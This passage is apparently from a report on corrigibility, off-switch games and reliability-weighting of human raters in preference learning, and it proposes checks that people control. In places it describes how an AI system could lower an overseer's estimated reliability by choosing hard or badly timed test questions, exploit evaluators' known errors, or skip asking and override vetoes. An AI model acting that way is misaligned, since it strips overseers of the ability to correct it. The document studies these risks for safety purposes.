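Armstrong's remedy resembles a rule that ordinary probabilities obey. No action, including asking or refusing to ask, may change the expected probability that a set of values u is correct:

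E[P(u is correct) after the action] = P(u is correct) now

A system that satisfied this rule would already value cake if it knew the answer would be cake. The rule must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise the system could still gain by avoiding a statement such as "the right option is whichever is harder", which favors neither cake nor death in advance but leads to a lower score. Armstrong also describes an indifferent agent, which gains nothing by blocking or encouraging a change to its values.

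A system that must defer only to reliable overseers can benefit from a lower estimate of an overseer's reliability. Suppose that developers require it to defer to anyone who scores at least 80% on test questions. The system is 99% sure of each of its actions, which are worth +1 or −1, and the overseer is right 95% of the time. The system calculates that deferring is worth 0.94 per action and acting alone is worth 0.98. It would therefore gain 0.04 per action if the overseer's score fell below 80%.

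If the system also selects the test questions, it can lower a rater's accuracy score without saying anything false. It can choose the hardest cases or send questions at the end of a long shift. Armstrong lists asking people when they are tired as one way an agent could steer the answers it receives. A correct statistical model would account for how the system chose the questions, but a simple accuracy score does not.

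More detailed knowledge of people's errors can also make those errors easier to exploit. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent may still do best by answering honestly if its evaluators' mistakes are random noise, but dishonest answers may score higher if it learns what causes the mistakes. A confusion matrix contains this kind of information when it shows which harmful responses an overseer tends to approve.

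### Recent work on fallible overseers

Neth shows that even a small chance of error can end deference in the off-switch game. Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, whose value to her could be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

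The threshold is low partly because the average loss from an unwanted booking is only 5. If that loss were 200, Rob would gain by asking as long as Alice's answer was wrong less than about a third of the time. But Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, a confident enough system will not defer.

Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice, which means giving up the option of overruling her, from learning from her answer. A system that only learns can always value her answer as information and still book the hotel against her wishes. Designers make the system uncertain about human values so that they don't have to specify those values correctly. Neth argues that they must instead specify the system's prior beliefs about those values correctly, which is probably just as hard.

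Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, used machine learning models to test how uncertainty affects whether a robot defers to a human. In each of 1,000 simulations, a human with randomly generated tastes gave a robot 30 noisy comparisons. The robot inferred the tastes and then acted, did nothing or deferred to the human. Robots that kept a range of plausible estimates sometimes deferred, while a robot that kept only its best estimate never did. A standard reward model also returns one score with no measure of uncertainty, so a system that relied on it to choose actions would lack this reason to defer.

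An overseer who reasons perfectly can still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The table shows the payoff from running the code for each of the four combinations of versions, which are equally likely.

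| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | +3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on the new version, which gives an average payoff of 1. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human because it has information she lacks. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less in the best joint strategy.

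Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows that a system's prediction about its overseer can prevent it from asking for help. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse, making the action worth −840. The operator can't see this. She knows only that such actions are worth 430 when the shelf is sound and that 30% of shelves are unsound, so she expects a gain of 49 and would let the robot proceed. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100. The robot predicts that she would approve, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

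The operator would have stopped the robot if she had known that it asks only when something is wrong. In this example she is competent, and the failure comes from poor communication between her and the robot. Tong's analysis suggests that repeated interaction can help, because the operator learns from outcomes and from the robot's past requests.

Other researchers look for reasons to defer that don't depend on uncertainty about preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a system learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy five standard requirements for accepting correction in every setting where the system could tamper with its own reward. It instead makes deference a separate value, which can hold even if the human often errs. This keeps the system from overriding a veto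 because it rates the overseer as unreliable, but it also leaves mistaken vetoes in force. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that a system that aims only for a good payoff never gains by consulting someone who answers at random.

Deferring too readily is also a failure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can learn to treat any challenge as a sign that their first answer was wrong, and give way even when the person is mistaken. This matters most for factual questions, where people want a system to tell them when they are wrong. But a system can say that it disagrees and still obey an order to stop.

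### Harmless and harmful uses

A self-driving car can ignore a toddler's orders and still be subject to human oversight, because its designers decide in advance, based on age, that small children may not control it. Whether the child agrees with the car makes no difference. But if the car estimated each adult's competence from how often that person agreed with its driving, every attempt to correct the car would make that person's next attempt less likely to succeed.

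A reliability estimate becomes dangerous when it is about the people who are supposed to correct the system, depends on the system's own judgment, and can lead the system to disregard their corrections. Any one of these features alone may be acceptable.

| Use | Whom it judges | Evidence | Effect on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining labels for bird photographs | Raters | Gold questions and other raters | People can still overrule the result |
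| Choosing which raters to retrain | Raters | Repeated items and gold questions | None until a person decides |
| Weighting preference labels as RE-PO does | Raters whose labels correct the learner | The learner's predictions | Weakens those that contradict the learner |
| Deciding whether to obey a stop order | The overseer | The system's view of the action | Can cancel the order |

Unlike in the veto example, disagreement can make a system more cautious without lowering its estimate of anyone's reliability. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates three raters, one of whom gives erratic scores to deceptive situations. The method lowers the reward for situations where the three scores differ most, so a dissenting rater makes the system less likely to act.

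A system's mistakes can also go uncorrected when it doesn't estimate anyone's reliability. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that if a system sends people only the answers it is unsure about, they never see its confident mistakes. Help from an AI model can have a similar effect if people start copying the model's errors. The paper cites a 2026 experiment by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI help more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

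## Setting reliability weights with checks that people control

A developer can weight raters without letting the learner determine whose labels count. This requires evidence about the raters from outside the model being trained, and people who can inspect and change the weights. The table lists the steps in order. Experiments support some of them, while others rest only on reasoning about how weighting can fail.

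| Step | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose what to compare labels with | Gold questions or extra labels | Experiments for factual labels, reasoning for values |
| 2. Have people with different views write the gold answers | Writers' time and many rejected questions | Reasoning |
| 3. Shrink each score toward the group average | Bad newcomers keep some influence | Experiments on a related problem |
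| 4. Limit the weights, and let only a person reverse votes | Guessers keep some influence, and some useful labels wait for review | Reasoning |
| 5. Keep corrections and stop orders out of the weighting | Review time and needless stops | Reasoning |
| 6. Keep records and hear appeals | Retests and protection of raters' privacy | Reasoning |

### Choosing the reference

When questions with known answers are available, these gold questions are the best reference because the score doesn't depend on the learner or the other raters. Otherwise, the developer can have several people independently label a sample of the same items and fit a model such as Dawid-Skene. Two extra labels on a tenth of the items add 20% to the cost of a data set with one label per item. Comparing raters with each other can make a sincere minority look unreliable, so the developer should lower a rater's weight only if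 consistency tests also show a problem.

The learner's predictions should only flag labels for people to review. The predictions take little effort to produce, but most flags may be false alarms, as they were when Luo and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels in their data. A reviewer can restore a good label that was wrongly flagged, whereas an automatic weight would reduce its influence.

### Who writes the gold answers

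Developers have long judged raters by agreement with their own staff. OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters and researchers still disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in InstructGPT and two similar projects. All three projects trained their models as if every label came from the same person.

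Agreement with researchers is a reasonable test of whether someone has understood the instructions, but on contested questions it selects people who share the researchers' views. In the earlier 80/20 example, if members of the majority write the gold answers for a random sample of items, minority raters will score 50% and majority raters 90%. If the gold questions come only from items where the two views agree, both groups will score 90%.

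Outsiders know little about how laboratories currently select raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes data collection as one of the most opaque parts of the process. It reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. It names NVIDIA's HelpSteer data sets as the largest recent releases. The quality checks for HelpSteer2 removed raters who often disagreed with others. Many new teams use feedback from AI models or existing reward models instead of human data, so the views built into those models replace the researchers' own.

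Using a language model to write gold answers has a similar problem. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* warns that preference labels are biased when a model proposes them, even if people check them afterwards, and when the worse response is made by altering a good one.

A better approach is to recruit people from outside the modeling team who together hold the main views on the subject. They answer candidate questions separately and write down their reasons, and the developer keeps only the questions they all agree on. If three people spend three minutes each on 100 candidates and agree on half, 50 gold questions take 15 hours of work. The developer still influences the result by choosing which views count as the main ones, and should record that choice.

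Liu and colleagues also want gold questions to have the same format and distribution as the ordinary items. Keeping only the questions on which everyone agrees makes the gold set less representative, because those questions are usually easier. A rater's gold score is then likely to overstate their reliability on the rest of the work.

### How many gold questions to use

If a rater scores 80% on 50 gold questions, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and halving it takes four times as many questions. The last column of the table below assumes that the rater also labels 184 ordinary comparisons, the average in MultiPref.

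| Gold questions | Margin of error at 80% | Extra work for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 11% |
| 50 | 11 points | 27% |
| 100 | 8 points | 54% |
| 200 | 6 points | 109% |

The uncertainty matters even more once the developer turns accuracy into a voting weight. An accuracy of 69% gives a log-odds weight of 0.80 and one of 91% gives 2.31, so with 50 questions the possible weights still span almost a threefold range.

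A fixed cutoff also fails some reliable raters by chance. If all 227 MultiPref raters were right 80% of the time and each answered 50 gold questions, about seven would score below 70%. Nearly all of those seven would pass if given another 50 questions, and retesting only them would take far fewer questions than testing everyone twice.

Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to 100 gold questions, because raters can more easily defeat a check that uses very few. For preference data, 50 per regular rater is a reasonable compromise if the developer spreads them over the whole period of work. New raters can start with fewer, as long as the developer treats their scores with caution.

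### Outside evidence without gold questions

Gold questions don't suit people who rate responses while using a chatbot, because the company doesn't choose what they ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing such users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Careful users should pick the stronger model's response more often:

P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

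μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with η = 0.2 picks it about 27 times. Since η can't be negative, the method can give a user's votes no weight but never reverses them.

Users' choices alone don't determine μ, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or barely attentive with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate it. If μ is the same for everyone, an error in it changes every user's estimated attentiveness but not the ranking of users by attentiveness.

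Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Training only on the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate by one to six percentage points when the two models being compared differed greatly in quality, but made no difference when both responses came from the same model. The simulated users either clicked at random or chose the response that a reward model scored higher, so none of them sincerely preferred the weaker model's answers. If the weaker model refused more requests like the one about disciplining pets, Ana would look inattentive.

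Another option is to judge the whole trained model on a small set of trusted comparisons, without scoring each rater directly. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that learns a reward and the raters' expertise together, and allows expertise to vary with the situation. The method uses the scaled model's formula, keeps expertise at zero or above, and chooses among saved versions of the model by their performance on a trusted subset of the data.

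*DORM* (2025) relies more on validation data, adjusting the weight of each comparison to improve the reward model's performance on that data. Its reward model, trained with 50,000 comparisons, scored 90.5% on RewardBench, a standard test. But the resulting weights favor the preferences of the people who labeled the validation data. The developer should also keep a second trusted set that isn't used to choose the weights, because repeated tuning on one set can fit the weights to its chance features.

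Raters may also be unable to judge some responses, however careful they are. Hosseini and colleagues describe reliability-aware preference learning (RAPL), a 2025 method by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that estimates the reliability of individual judgments and weights reward model training accordingly. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes a similar change to the Bradley-Terry model, so that it accounts for how well a rater's feedback on a comparison should match the rater's real values, given their knowledge and ability to judge. In a setting where raters were likely to make mistakes, this produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

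This is a promising way to handle the rater who doesn't know the time in Singapore, because it can reduce her influence on that question without treating her as unreliable about everything. The developer still has to use questions with known answers to show that the model of her knowledge is right.

### Turning scores into weights

A score based on ten questions deserves less trust than one based on 100. Shrinkage allows for this by moving each score toward the group average, and moving it further when there is less evidence:

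estimate = ω × (rater's score) + (1 − ω) × (group average)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the raters' true reliabilities, and V is the variance that chance adds to a score. If the group averages 80%, V is roughly 0.8 × 0.2 divided by the number of gold questions. The developer can estimate τ² by subtracting V from the variance of the observed scores. For example, if scores on 50 questions have a standard deviation of 9.8 points, their variance is about 0.0096, of which chance accounts for 0.0032. The remaining 0.0064 is the estimate of τ², which corresponds to a standard deviation of eight points in true reliability.

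In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested shrinkage on a related problem, differences in how people use a rating scale. Raj used a reward model's output to predict how each of 1,394 people had scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Using a separate formula for each person lowered the prediction error by 7.0% compared with one formula for everyone. Shrinking the individual formulas toward the average lowered it by 8.6% and improved predictions for 77% of people compared with the unshrunk formulas.

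This is good evidence for shrinkage when there is little data per person, but not for reliability weights. The reward model picked the preferred response 68% of the time both with and without the adjustment. Part of the gain came from learning how high each person usually rates, so that part remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding emotions, similarly uses a prior to stabilize reliability estimates for raters with few comparisons. It notes that these are a model's estimates, not independent measures of accuracy. Developers should label them that way wherever a manager might use them to dismiss someone.

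Suppose a pool of raters has an average reliability of 80% and a true standard deviation of eight percentage points. The developer decides to treat every rater as between 60% and 90% reliable, which keeps the log-odds weights between 0.41 and 2.20.

| Rater | Gold score | Shrunk estimate | Weight before limits | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 5 of 10 | 71% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Eli | 50 of 100 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
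| Fay | 200 of 200 | 98% | 3.78 | 2.20 |
| Gus | 20 of 100 | 32% | −0.75 | 0 until someone reviews his work |

Dee and Eli both got half their questions right, but Dee answered only ten, which is weak evidence, so her estimate stays closer to the average. If she is guessing, the developer will end up using some bad labels until she has answered more gold questions.

The upper limit keeps any one person from having too much influence. Two average raters who agree with each other, each with a weight of 1.39, outvote Fay by 2.77 to 2.20. Without the limit, she would outvote them. The limit wastes some of her skill if she is almost always right, but it reduces the damage if she has found the answer key.

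The lower limit keeps a low score from removing people like Eli from the data, but it also means a guesser can decide the result when two average raters disagree. If consistency tests show that Eli is clicking at random, a manager can retrain or replace him, which is better than having the developer pay for labels it then ignores.

Gus does much worse than chance on yes-or-no questions with clear answers. He may have misread the instructions as asking for the worse response, and a short conversation with him could confirm it. TriTrust would reverse his votes automatically. RW-DPO can do something similar to individual labels, fully reversing any whose weight falls below a set level.

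Automatically reversing a rater's labels backfires if the learned reward points in the wrong direction. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside evidence to determine the direction, and asking Gus what he thought the task was provides some. His labels go unused until then, which is a small loss unless the pool contains many raters like him.

These weights apply directly when several people label the same item, but with one label per item there are no votes to weight. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each rater's training loss by a reliability score based on consistency tests. A developer could instead use the shrunk and limited gold score as the multiplier. The learner's predictions would then not affect the multiplier, and drift tests could show whether the weighting still favored the learner's own judgment.

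### Choosing whom to ask

Reliability estimates can also help decide which rater should answer each new question. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) select the rater whose next answer should help the reward model most. Freedman and colleagues extend this method to a system that plans several steps ahead and weighs the value of each answer against its cost.

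In one simulation, a system recommends research conferences to a student. It can ask three professors which kinds of papers are more relevant: one answers at random, one does barely better than chance, and one is almost always right. Over 20 versions of the task, the system earned more reward by choosing which professor to ask and when to ask than by asking professors at random or following a fixed schedule. It also estimated relevance more accurately.

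A less reliable rater is sometimes the better one to ask, because their repeated answers can show how large the score difference between two responses is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an ordinary rater prefers the better response 88% of the time when the difference is 2, and 62% when it is 0.5. A nearly perfect rater picks the better response almost every time in both cases, so their answers don't show how large the difference is.

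Freedman and colleagues assume that all raters share the same values and differ only in how well they judge. If their values differ, sending most questions to the "best" rater gives that person's values extra influence, even when all the weights are equal. A developer can select raters this way for factual questions and assign questions of value at random across groups. People should also set the selection rule, because a learner that chose its own raters could favor those who agree with it. Assigning a fixed share of questions at random, perhaps a fifth, makes such favoritism easier to detect.

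### Corrections and stop orders

Reliability weights suit large numbers of routine labels, where losing a few good ones does little harm. They are riskier for corrections, because the first person to notice a new kind of failure disagrees with the learner and probably with most other raters, and weighting would treat that disagreement as a likely mistake.

The developer can give raters a separate way to report problems and assign someone to check every report. Confirmed corrections can enter training at full weight or become gold questions. If raters report problems with 1% of 10,000 items and each report takes five minutes to check, the review takes about eight hours. Reports should not affect the reporter's reliability score, because otherwise people with low scores will have a reason to keep quiet.

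A stop order should take effect before anyone judges whether it was right. The authority to give one should depend on a person's role, which people assign in advance, and never on how often that person agrees with the system. Otherwise each objection could weaken the next, as it did in the example of repeated vetoes. Where stopping midway is dangerous, designers can define a safe way to stop, such as having a car pull over.

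Some stop orders will be mistakes. If overseers needlessly stop one action in 50 and each stop causes a ten-minute delay, the delays add up to a little over three hours per 1,000 actions. People can review the orders afterwards and remove an overseer who misuses the power. The system can provide evidence for that review, but it should not decide the outcome or lower the overseer's authority in the meantime.

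### Records and appeals

Nobody can check a weight without the data behind it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes standards for auditing and disclosure to improve society's oversight of such systems. For reliability weights, the most useful records are:

- every original label, with a code for the rater, the date, the order of the responses on the screen and the version of the instructions
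- each gold answer, who wrote it and why, and any later change
- each rater's score before and after shrinkage, the final weight and the limits in force at the time
- every report, stop order and reversed vote, with the name of the person who reviewed it and the result.

The original labels matter most, because someone can use them to recompute the weights by a different method. But the records also link people to their views on sensitive subjects, so the developer should store names separately from the codes and limit who can match them.

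A rater with a low score should learn what the score is based on and how it affects their work. To contest it, they need to see at least some of the questions they missed. Those questions can't serve as secret tests again, so each appeal leaves fewer test questions to use. Someone who didn't write the gold answers should review the disputed questions without knowing which answer came from the rater.

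Suppose a rater scored 40 out of 50, and the reviewer finds that three of the ten misses were due to errors in the answer key. The score rises to 43 out of 50, or 86%. The developer then has to rescore everyone who answered those three questions, since other raters may have lost or gained points by mistake. If the reviewer finds that thoughtful people could defend either answer to a question, it should no longer count toward anyone's score.

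Appeals can also reveal faults that statistics miss, such as unclear instructions or a run of hard items at the end of a shift. If many successful appeals come from people with the same view, the gold answers probably favor another view. The developer should then have a different group write new answers before using the weights again.
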